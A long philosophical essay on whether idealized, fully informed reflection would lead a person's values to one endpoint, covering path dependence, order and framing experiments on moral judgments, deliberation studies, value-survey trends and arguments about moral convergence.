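If the adviser does have a personality, it might come from the person she started as, or from the lives she sampled and their order. So she either has no preference or has one that may depend on her history. Ines's case is harder still, because her adviser must appreciate both a devotion to patterns that no human has felt and the human life that lacks it.

Norlin objects that Rosati never quite shows that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also points out that she has refuted only theories that require knowing everything. A theory that required only what a person is *capable* of knowing would escape her argument, and Rosati might accept it. This is a fair defence of informed-desire theories in general, but it helps less with path dependence, because Ines would still have to learn even a finite list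 of things in some order. Such a theory would also leave her judging the patterns without the concepts needed to understand them.

Rosati's other argument, about authority, is that a person's good should have some connection with what she cares about. Someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie that a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. Rosati is unsure how far to press this argument. She allows that an informed self can have authority if it still addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a wider view, but she warns that becoming informed may change a person so much that she acquires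 repugnant traits along with the knowledge.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that the changes full information brings are beneficial, and that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of her motivation, so the theory can take them into account. This may answer the worry that learning more facts would corrupt a person, but it doesn't help us choose between two informed versions of Ines if each regards her own changes as the beneficial ones.

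### Advice that the facts do not require

Railton's account was meant to handle cases where an adviser differs greatly from the person she advises. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's fully informed self loves proving theorems. It would be silly to conclude that proving theorems is good for the labourer, and Railton's account avoids this conclusion because we ask what the informed self wants the labourer to want.

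Shemmer accepts that Sobel and Rosati have refuted the account as usually stated, but sets their argument aside to raise another problem. The adviser needs some standard for turning her own wants into advice. A wine expert wouldn't recommend an expensive bottle to someone who can't taste the difference, but only because the expert already has an idea of what is good for that person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the account was supposed to define.

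Shemmer imagines a fully informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but didn't require. The informed self wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to comply. Shemmer considers four readings of Railton and keeps only one, which rules out recommendations that rest on changes of desire the informed self can't justify publicly, such as the conversion. Shemmer thinks this reading gives determinate answers. He also says, without arguing for it there, that it escapes Sobel's and Rosati's objection.

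Shemmer's rule is the most promising defence against path dependence because it identifies where order can matter. If the facts require a certain response, everyone who reasons well should reach it eventually, whatever they learned first. If the facts allow several responses, the order in which a person happens to learn things can decide which one she reaches. The rule discards these optional responses. But Shemmer concludes that what remains doesn't match our ordinary idea of what is good for a person. An adviser who came to love choral singing through responses the facts allowed but did not require might be unable to recommend it, though singing could well make Ines's life better. Shemmer's result is consistent with Loeb's earlier argument that no single theory can satisfy both the intuition that a person's good is tied to what moves her and the intuition that better knowledge gives her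 a better view of it.

The rule also keeps less than one might hope. If Hume was right, facts can require a change in a person's values only in combination with commitments the person already has, and when those commitments conflict, someone has to decide which should give way.

### The galaxy-sized self and the egoist novel

If we take full information literally, the adviser becomes Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, who preferred the tiny machines to the happy puppies. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith doubts that anything like an ordinary human could hold so much knowledge. He is not greatly troubled that this being might not be *him*, since some psychological continuity might be enough. He is more troubled that there might be several such beings with different values. Ordinary values already depend on chance. In his example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency,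 and soon he is living in Delaware, reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Fully informed selves might likewise differ depending on which novel or experience came first, even though each eventually has them all. Another galaxy-sized Carlsmith, who developed from the same man by a different route, might argue just as earnestly for the puppies.

In one thought experiment, reading a certain novel turns altruists into egoists. An altruist could know exactly what the book contains, and know that reading it would convert him, without being converted, so learning everything may not require reading it. Carlsmith points out that such an accurate forecast doesn't settle whether the change would be an improvement. So one fully informed person might be an altruist who knows the novel's contents without having read it, and another might be an egoist who has read it.

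A defender of the novel can say that the altruist still lacks the experience of finding egoism compelling. The heroin case suggests that this experience needn't count for much. However, Carlsmith gives a case that is harder to dismiss, in which people regularly come to think of bliss as the highest good after spending time in machines that produce it. The machines give the brain a very strong reward, but he supposes that it doesn't differ in kind from the reward of travel, good food or romantic love. Someone who calls the resulting change a distortion needs to explain why falling in love isn't one.

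Dependence on order is an imperfect test of whether to distrust an influence. If the novel converts only people who haven't yet met a good reply to it, that seems a reason for suspicion. But the test is too strict, because people's attachments to their friends and home towns depend on timing too. It may also be too lax. Carlsmith imagines an idea that is somehow wrong but so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All the routes would then lead to one endpoint, and he would still be afraid of it. He grants that a subjectivist may have no way to say what is wrong with the idea, and that the story fits badly with Hume's view.

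Carlsmith stops asking his possible selves for a final verdict and treats them as advisers he may or may not follow. One of them is a ghost that can go anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but is hardly more intelligent than he is. He trusts it partly because it is so easy to understand. If the ghost made copies of itself and built a civilization, he would trust that civilization at first, then less as it became stranger, and in the end his decision to defer to it would be more an act of creation than a discovery. This seems a sensible attitude for Ines to take towards her own possible selves, though it means accepting that nothing settled the matter before she chose.

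### A model with two arguments

Simple arithmetic shows how order can matter when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Ines has three commitments, with a number for the strength of each:

- *a*, that her language should survive even at some cost to other people, has strength 4.
- *b*, that everyone's interests count equally, has strength 5.
- *c*, that she owes more to her own family than to strangers, has strength 5.5.

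Argument X convinces her that *a* and *b* conflict, since equal concern rules out favouring one small language at other people's expense. Argument Y convinces her that *b* and *c* conflict. Whenever an argument convinces her that two commitments conflict, she gives up the weaker one, and the stronger one gains 1 in strength because she has just defended it and begins to rely on it more.

| | X, then Y | Y, then X |
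|---|---|---|
| At the start | *a* 4, *b* 5, *c* 5.5 | *a* 4, *b* 5, *c* 5.5 |
| After one argument | *b* 6, *c* 5.5 | *a* 4, *c* 6.5 |
| After both | *b* 7 | *a* 4, *c* 6.5 |

If Ines hears X first, she gives up her commitment to the language in favor of equal concern. Her commitment to equal concern then grows stronger, so when she hears Y, she gives up her commitment to the family too. If she hears Y first, she gives up equal concern in favor of the family, and when she then hears X, she has nothing left to weigh against the language. She hears the same two arguments and follows the same rule both times, but the two orders leave her with entirely different commitments.

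More reflection of the same kind wouldn't make the two Ineses agree. If the Ines who kept only *b* reconsidered the others at their original strengths, *b* would beat both. If the other Ines reconsidered *b*, *c* would beat it again. Each could also know that the opposite order would have led her to a different conclusion. She might then say that the other Ines gave too much weight to whichever argument came first, but the other could say the same of her.

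The order would matter even without the extra point for winning. X then Y would leave only *c*, because *b* would eliminate *a* and then lose to *c*, while Y then X would still leave *a* and *c*. With X first, Ines would have abandoned her language for a principle that she later abandoned too. If she restored any commitment that had lost to one she later abandoned, both orders would leave *a* and *c*. But this repair fails if winning adds more than 0.5, because when X comes first, *b* becomes strong enough to beat *c* and is never abandoned.

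The order matters in this model exactly when the strength of *b* lies between the strengths of *a* and *c*. If *b* is stronger than both, it survives in either order, and if it is weaker than both, it loses in either order. If the three strengths were independent random draws from the same range, *b* would be in the middle a third of the time. So even a rule that never lets Ines reconsider anything would usually give the same result in either order in this small case.

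Ines could also wait until she has heard both arguments and then resolve both conflicts at once. The order would no longer matter, since she would have the same strengths and conflicts in front of her either way. Two consistent sets leave out nothing that they could include. One contains only *b*, and the other contains *a* and *c*. To choose between them she needs a rule:

| Rule for comparing the sets | *b* alone | *a* and *c* | Ines keeps |
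|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total strength | 5 | 9.5 | *a* and *c* |
| Strongest single commitment | 5 | 5.5 | *a* and *c* |
| Highest average strength | 5 | 4.75 | *b* |
| Strongest weakest commitment | 5 | 4 | *b* |

Someone who thinks a person should keep as many of her attachments as she can will prefer the total, while someone who thinks she should keep only what she holds firmly will prefer to look at the weakest commitment. The numbers are no reason to prefer either view, so although Ines has removed the effect of order, she is back to choosing among procedures. The rules disagree over the same two endpoints that the different orders produced.

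### What the invented cases leave open

The model refutes the claim that full information guarantees one endpoint, because a single consistent counterexample is enough. The cases of the adviser and the novel also show that the usual ways of securing a single endpoint, such as amnesia or presenting everything in every form, raise further problems. But an invented example doesn't refute a subjectivist who says only that careful reflection *tends* to lead a person to much the same place, because a tendency can have exceptions.

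The cases can't show whether Ines resembles the model. Someone chose 5 for *b* because it lies between 4 and 5.5. In a real person the strengths might be so unequal that order rarely mattered, or so close that it mattered constantly. People might cling to a commitment after defending it, or they might keep doubting it and return to what they gave up. Nobody has ever been in the position of the adviser who has been both a surgeon and a shepherd, so readers who disagree about how she would feel can't find out who is right.

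Researchers can partly test the effect of order on a small scale by presenting the same moral cases or arguments to different people in different orders, then checking whether their conclusions differ and whether any difference lasts. This wouldn't reveal where a thousand years of reflection leads, but it would give some idea of how easily people's values change and how far they change back.

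## Experiments on whether order and setting change moral conclusions

Psychologists and philosophers have run many experiments of this kind. Some vary the wording of a case instead of the order, and others ask people for their political views before and after they discuss politics in a group. The participants thought for minutes or days, and none had to judge anything as strange as the patterns in Ines's case.

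### Trolley cases in two orders

In two thought experiments, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the person. Philosophers often defend these judgments with the *doctrine of double effect*, which says that killing someone as a means to a good result is worse than killing someone as a side effect of achieving it.

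Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups read such cases. People who read Push first tended to condemn both it and Switch. People who read Switch first tended to accept it but still condemned Push. The order mostly changed the verdict on Switch, and it affected philosophers about as much as the other groups.

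At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first accepted it, against 46% of those who had read Push first. The gap grew when the order of another pair of cases, about luck in the harm people cause, favoured the same answer: 70% accepted the doctrine when both pairs were ordered to make people see a difference, and 28% when both were ordered the other way. Every philosopher had read the same cases by then, so this is path dependence in the strict sense, though over minutes.

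Schwitzgebel thinks that the order in which many philosophers saw the cases influenced their verdicts, and that they then picked a principle to justify those verdicts. A commenter under his post objected that fitting principles to judgments about cases is the right way to do ethics, at least for those who think particular judgments come first. Even if that method is sound, it would have led people who had read the same things in a different order to different principles.

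### Whether reflection or expertise helps

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or Drop, a variant in which pulling a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). They told a randomly chosen half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other half.

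Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

Reflection did not reduce the effect of order, though it did change people's answers. Of those told to reflect, 39% rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. Philosophical training did not reduce the effect either, and the sample was large enough that the researchers would very probably have noticed even a small reduction. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these cases or had held a stable opinion beforehand. It looked larger among ethics professors,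 but that could easily be chance. Later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

The same participants also read about disasters expected to kill hundreds of people. In one, a safe programme would save 200 of 800 people, and a risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the questionnaire described the results as people saved, 32% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 79% when it described the same results as people dying. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. People who had heard of such framing effects showed them just as strongly.

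The wording had a weaker effect in the second disaster, where people's choices moved towards those that others had made under the opposite wording. People seem to have tried to stay consistent with their first answer. One defence of answering differently is that "200 people will be saved" suggests *at least* 200 and "600 people will die" at least 600, so the two descriptions aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have had the same effect whenever people read it.

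The result about principles is less secure. It matters most for idealized values, because a general principle can guide a person's later reflection in a way that a verdict on a boxcar can't. This table gives the share of philosophers who accepted the doctrine of double effect:

| Study and group | Order favouring a distinction | Order favouring no distinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, one pair of cases | 62% | 46% |
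| 2012, two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, two pairs, PhDs working in ethics | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, one pair | 59% | 62% |

The effect did not reappear in 2015, but only 66 philosophers in that study were both unfamiliar with the earlier research and in conditions close to the original, too few to confirm or refute it. The 2015 questionnaire also left out the cases about luck, so it didn't test the largest shift, from 70% to 28%. The choice of cases did affect a different principle. After reading Drop, 32% of philosophers said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% after reading Push. So there is good evidence that order changes verdicts on some cases, and much weaker evidence that it changes the principles people would carry into further reflection.

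### How many judgments stay put

We can also use these experiments to estimate how many judgments would have been the same either way. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, suggests subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In one of the 2012 comparisons, 70% of participants gave a certain answer in one order and 54% gave it in the other. She takes the difference, 16%, as the chance that order determined a randomly chosen person's judgment, which leaves an 84% chance that it didn't. Across the significant effects she collected, an average of about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same.

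McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, reject this inference because a difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals change their answers. In the example, 16% of people change their answer if everyone affected by the order moves in the same direction. If some move in the opposite direction, the changes partly cancel out in the group percentages, so the share who change could arithmetically be anywhere from 16% to 76%. The higher figures are implausible because the order would have to push many people one way and many others the opposite way. Even so, 80% is better read as an upper limit on the share of judgments that stay the same than as an estimate.

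McDonald and colleagues combined results from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, to test whether people judge moral cases differently when the description stresses gains rather than losses. They did not study the order of cases. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. With an effect of 0.22, the average person given one description gives a higher rating than about 59% of people given the other, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Answers under the two descriptions therefore mostly overlap, but McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral judgments are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests.

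Demaree-Cotton gives another reason for optimism. Psychologists usually choose dilemmas that are hard to judge, and research outside ethics finds weaker framing effects when people hold strong attitudes or the case is extreme. Order had no detectable effect on Push-like cases in several studies, and only a small one in a 2015 study. This fits the invented example of Ines's three commitments, in which order mattered only when the commitment involved in both conflicts was moderately strong. But the reasons for expecting everyday judgments to be stable don't apply to the case of Ines's descendants, which is very far from ordinary life and involves patterns she has no strong attitude to.

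A judgment can also stay the same while the person becomes less sure of it. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing may change the strength of moral intuitions even when it leaves their content alone. A change in strength that makes no difference today could then decide which commitment Ines gives up when she meets the next argument. However, Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's views about *which* features of a situation matter morally. If people kept the same list of considerations and only the weights varied, that would be a useful kind of stability, but Ines needs the weights to decide about her language.

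### Groups that moved apart and groups that moved together

Idealization procedures often involve discussion, such as debate among copies of a person, and experiments on group deliberation suggest that the design of the discussion matters a good deal.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, talked with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The division between the cities had grown significantly, and people within each group agreed more (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie 2006, working paper). *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie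 2010) adds that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so politeness alone is unlikely to explain the change.

America in One Room, an experiment described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), had nearly the opposite result. The organizers brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, with moderators and balanced briefing materials. A control group answered the same questions without taking part. Before the event, Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarized on 26 of 49 policy proposals. By the end, they had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and significantly closer on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). An article in Persuasion, evidently by one of the organizers, instead reports significant movement on all 26.

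Sunstein (2000) had already noticed that Fishkin's earlier groups did not systematically polarize, and he called this "undoubtedly" a product of the setting, in which people receive materials on each issue. He may be right about the materials, but the Colorado discussions put like-minded people together while America in One Room mixed them, and the two also differed in length, size and topics. Nobody randomly assigned similar people to one or the other, so we can't tell which difference affected the results. Learning facts might also explain some of the movement. The organizers observed that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others, which may be closer to Alfred discovering that his puppy is a robot than to a change in what anyone ultimately values.

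Even with these doubts, the contrast is a reason for caution about debates among copies. Nine copies of Ines would resemble the Boulder group more than the room of mixed voters, because they would start with the same attachments. If they moved closer to each other and further from where she started, their agreement would be poor evidence that they had found what she values. Nine copies developed from earlier or later periods of her life might reach a different conclusion. Inviting outsiders would make the discussion more balanced, but other people's values would then help shape hers, and someone would have to choose the outsiders and decide what a balanced briefing on the patterns would contain.

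### From minutes to an ideal limit

An effect that survives a minute of reflection might persist or disappear over a thousand years of it. Suppose two versions of Ines hear the same two arguments in opposite orders, and the strength of some commitment then differs by 1 between them. If they hear the same things from then on, and each round of reflection multiplies the difference by a positive number *r*, the difference after *n* rounds is *r*ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero if *r* is less than 1 and grows if *r* is greater than 1.

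| Value of *r* | Difference after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | about 11.5 |

A questionnaire measures the initial difference, but where people end up depends mostly on *r*. If people keep reconsidering views they gave up, *r* is probably below 1 and the order hardly matters in the end. If they use each conclusion as a premise for the next, small early differences may grow.

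The little evidence about *r* is mixed. A teaching summary from PolicyEd (2022) says that America in One Room moderated political attitudes in the short run, and includes a question for students about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". The article in Persuasion reports that a year later participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the preferences they had formed by the end of the weekend. Both could be true, since a person can drift back on many policies without drifting far enough to change a vote. People who go home also return to the same friends and news, so a return to old views may be due more to those surroundings than to longer thought.

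The order in which philosophers happened to first meet moral cases could also have influenced their views for decades. Many philosophers think it permissible to turn a trolley onto a looping track where hitting one person is what stops it from reaching five others. In a comment under *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Mike Otsuka suggests that they may think so partly because they first met the looping case alongside the ordinary Switch case. In an experiment that Demaree-Cotton includes, 34% of people rejected turning the trolley onto the loop after reading Switch, compared with 56% after reading a Push-like case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present trolley cases and the views they defend. But that is a weak test of Otsuka's idea, because authors may present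 the cases in a different order from the one in which they first met them.

Real reflection also involves many influences at once, and Demaree-Cotton considers the worry that their effects might accumulate. If each of ten influences had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. She knew of no work on how several frames interact, and McDonald and colleagues still called it unclear whether different kinds of framing add up or multiply. The effects might also partly cancel. If ten influences shifted a person's view by equal amounts in random directions, the view would typically end up only about three shifts from where it started. If the content of the arguments steadily shifts the view in one direction, its effect will eventually outweigh the random ones.

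A moral realist can hope for such a steady push because they think some arguments really are better than others, but a subjectivist can hope for it only where Ines's existing values favour one side. For her question about the patterns, or about a language she both loves and wishes she didn't, there may be no steady push, and then the chance effects of order would not average out to any particular answer.

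## Surveys and history on whether moral views converge

Experiments are too short to show whether anything steadily pushes moral views in one direction. Surveys that have asked the same questions for forty years might show it, and so might the opinions of people who think about ethics for a living. Neither the survey respondents nor the ethicists have finished reflecting, but if people from very different backgrounds were moving towards the same values, that would be some reason to expect different runs of Ines's reflection to end close together too.

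### Forty years of answers from 76 countries

The World Values Survey has interviewed representative samples of adults around the world since 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places each society on two scales, using a method that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed. One scale runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less importance. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as equality and a say in political decisions.

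In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse report the survey researchers' finding that societies tend to move towards secular-rational and self-expression values as they industrialize and then come to depend more on knowledge than manufacturing. According to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, Welzel's university presented one version of the map, covering 111 societies, as a sign that humanity is still making "emancipatory moral progress" despite lasting cultural differences.

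Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the same survey to ask whether countries are becoming more alike. They analyzed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. They rescaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and measured the spread of the averages in each round. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and personal freedom, rising by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is justifiable, and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

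They also measured how far each country was from the median country across all 40 questions. This distance grew by about 0.003 per round, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale over the whole period. The average change is small, although the change on a few questions is large. The average change was about the same among the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds, so the survey's gradual inclusion of more varied countries can't explain it.

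Two countries' values can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Hong Kong and Canada both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Between those years, the average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. If Hong Kong is on the same path but moving more slowly, the gap could eventually close. In the following invented example, acceptance of some practice follows the same S-shaped curve in two countries, but the second country is 40 years behind.

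| Year | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A survey that ran from year 0 to year 40 would find two countries diverging rapidly even though they eventually converge. Jackson and Medvedev found that the real divergence slowed in later rounds, as one would expect near the middle of this table, but also as one would expect if countries were settling permanently at different levels. Some changes don't look like a delay. Between their first and last surveys, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries have become more alike, and that the link between wealth and distinctive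 values is clear in Europe but not in Asia or Africa.

None of this measures reflection directly. Each round of the survey samples different people, and most of them presumably answer without much thought. Whether the trends are evidence about idealized values depends on what caused them.

### Why values might agree for other reasons

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *WAM-convergence* for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. These people would want whatever is best, and would change their aims if they learned that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen, and they don't think moral agreement today or moral progress so far is strong evidence for it.

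Much present moral agreement is about things that help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both favour curing diseases. But with much better technology, the first might want minds in constant, undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second would see little value in that. People who agree now may disagree about what to do next once the easy improvements have been made.

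People also have reasons to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until 1890, when the church's president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval is probably sincere, which makes it harder to infer people's reflective values from their sincere beliefs.

Moral progress is hard to use as evidence of convergence because we judge it by the values it produced. MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow Douglas Hofstadter's image of a person watching the sun set over the sea who marvels that the line of reflected light points straight at them. People with modern Western values will likewise tend to see history as heading towards the right values. History might have gone differently if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have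 spread because they suit industrial economies, or because trading partners find it useful to resemble each other. If so, they might not keep spreading once machines do most of the work.

Moral progress also looks less steady by some standards. On the total utilitarian view, which says to maximize the sum of well-being, smaller families may have been an enormous loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that more than a billion people would live in the United States if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that many past improvements happened because mistreated groups protested, which chickens and people who will never be born can't do.

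A subjectivist, unlike a realist, doesn't need the trend to be heading towards an independent truth. If wealth and security let people act on values they would have held had they felt safe, the trend might be a rough guide to what they would value on reflection. It probably isn't a guide if people adopted the values because a powerful neighbour held them. Most large changes in the survey could have come from either source, and the survey can't separate the two.

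### What professional philosophers believe

Professional philosophers have reflected on ethics more than most people, and mostly without military or commercial pressure to reach particular conclusions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed. One question asked about three traditional theories of ethics. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, consequentialism judges acts by their results, and virtue ethics starts from good character.

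| Theory | Accept it or lean towards it | Choose only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |

Another 18% gave some other answer. Respondents could choose more than one theory, so the middle column and the other answers add up to more than 100%. The sample is not a perfect cross-section of the profession. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about 80% described themselves as belonging to the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities. Despite their similar training, no theory had the support of a majority.

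Respondents agreed more about particular cases than about moral theories. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible, 75% thought capital punishment impermissible, and 63% would divert a trolley to save five people at the cost of one. They were more divided over eating animals: 48% accepted eating both meat and other animal products, 27% accepted only the other products, and 18% accepted neither. So people can share many verdicts without sharing a theory. That is reassuring for everyday ethics, but less so for judging the far future, where there are few familiar cases and people may have to rely more on theory.

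A split among experts doesn't establish that a question has no answer. Of the same philosophers, 27% favored one theory of time and 38% another, and few people would conclude that there is no fact about what time is like. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't offer the majority's opinion as a guide to it. The philosophers seem to expect some disagreement to last, since 70% thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree and 19% thought they can't. But that question was about evidence in general, and someone can accept that such disagreement is rational without thinking that moral disagreements would survive ideal reflection.

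Some of the philosophers had also answered a smaller survey in 2009, so Bourget and Chalmers could compare the same people's answers eleven years apart. Consequentialism lost about four percentage points and virtue ethics gained about four, relative to the other theories. Most of the changes across the survey were under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net changes, so they would not show it if 10% of the group had moved from deontology to consequentialism and another 10% had moved the other way. The group as a whole was not noticeably closer to agreeing on one theory after eleven years.

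### How far a longer walk would take people

Eleven years is still very little reflection by the standards of an idealization procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are close together whatever directions they chose, but this is no reason to think they will be close after a hundred miles. Two who walk straight in directions that differ by 10 degrees will be about 1.7 metres apart after ten metres and about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

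Reflection might wander more than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest modelling it as a random walk, in which each new argument or experience moves a view one step in a random direction. After *n* steps, two views that start together are typically about √(2*n*) steps apart. The model leaves out any tendency to return towards the starting point. Suppose instead that before each step a person's view moves back to 90% of its current distance from the starting point, which is the factor *r* = 0.9 from the earlier example of two versions of Ines.

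| Number of steps | Typical distance apart, no return | Typical distance apart, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 3.2 |

If moral views change as a random walk, they drift apart for as long as people go on thinking. If something pulls them back even modestly, they stay within a few steps of each other forever. The two cases look almost the same after two or three steps, so a survey of people who have barely started thinking can't distinguish them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that views being close now is poor evidence that they will be close later, but it is equally poor evidence that they will be far apart. The random walk predicts divergence mainly because it assumes that nothing pulls a view back.

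### Reasons to hope for some convergence

Many moral disagreements may rest on disagreements about facts. Two people may argue about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other moral disagreements may rest on errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could help with both, and might find arguments that no human has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that future people will have much more accurate beliefs and make far fewer obvious mistakes.

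They also think wealth may make people more altruistic. A person's wish for comfort is fairly easy to satisfy, but a wish to help others can absorb almost any amount of money, so people who are a million times richer may spend most of the extra on others. There is little sign of this yet. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

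MacAskill and Moorhouse accept these points but think they support only limited optimism. Some disagreements could remain even after better information corrected every mistake. People may also not care what their reflective selves conclude. In one of their examples, you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer favour your partner over strangers, and so would spend the money for a birthday present differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. A wiser self could explain its reasons, but a person with ordinary abilities and a few hours to spare might be no more persuaded than a Sumerian priest would be by an argument for online privacy.

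Their conclusion depends on what counts as convergence. They think that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, so even two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best would each think the other's ideal future a great waste. If moral realism is true, people may come to hold the correct view and still not want to act on it. If it is false, the free parameters they find in ethics are an obstacle to convergence. They compare relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of "an astronomical haystack". Two people can fail this demanding standard and still agree that Ines's patterns are worthless.

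MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. Much of his hope rests on people with different values trading with each other rather than coming to agree.

### Whether small differences between people become large

Yudkowsky has argued that a future governed by values slightly different from ours could be almost worthless to us. If its designers left out our dislike of boredom, for example, its inhabitants might repeat one excellent experience forever. The problem comes from strong optimization, a search through an enormous range of possible futures for the one that scores highest. Two sets of values can lead to the same decision in nearly every ordinary choice and still have very different highest-scoring futures.

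Yudkowsky's argument was about AI, but Carlsmith has pointed out that no crucial step involves AI, so it applies to humans too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure a painful disease, but given control of a galaxy, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions that disagree slightly about the best pleasure, with each regarding the others' galaxies as wasted.

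Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that each person should trust only themselves, and only as they are at this moment, since even reading a book or having indigestion might slightly change their values. Carlsmith explores this position without endorsing it. He thinks that many humans would make a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that anyone who relies on the argument needs to say much more about when similar values lead to very different futures.

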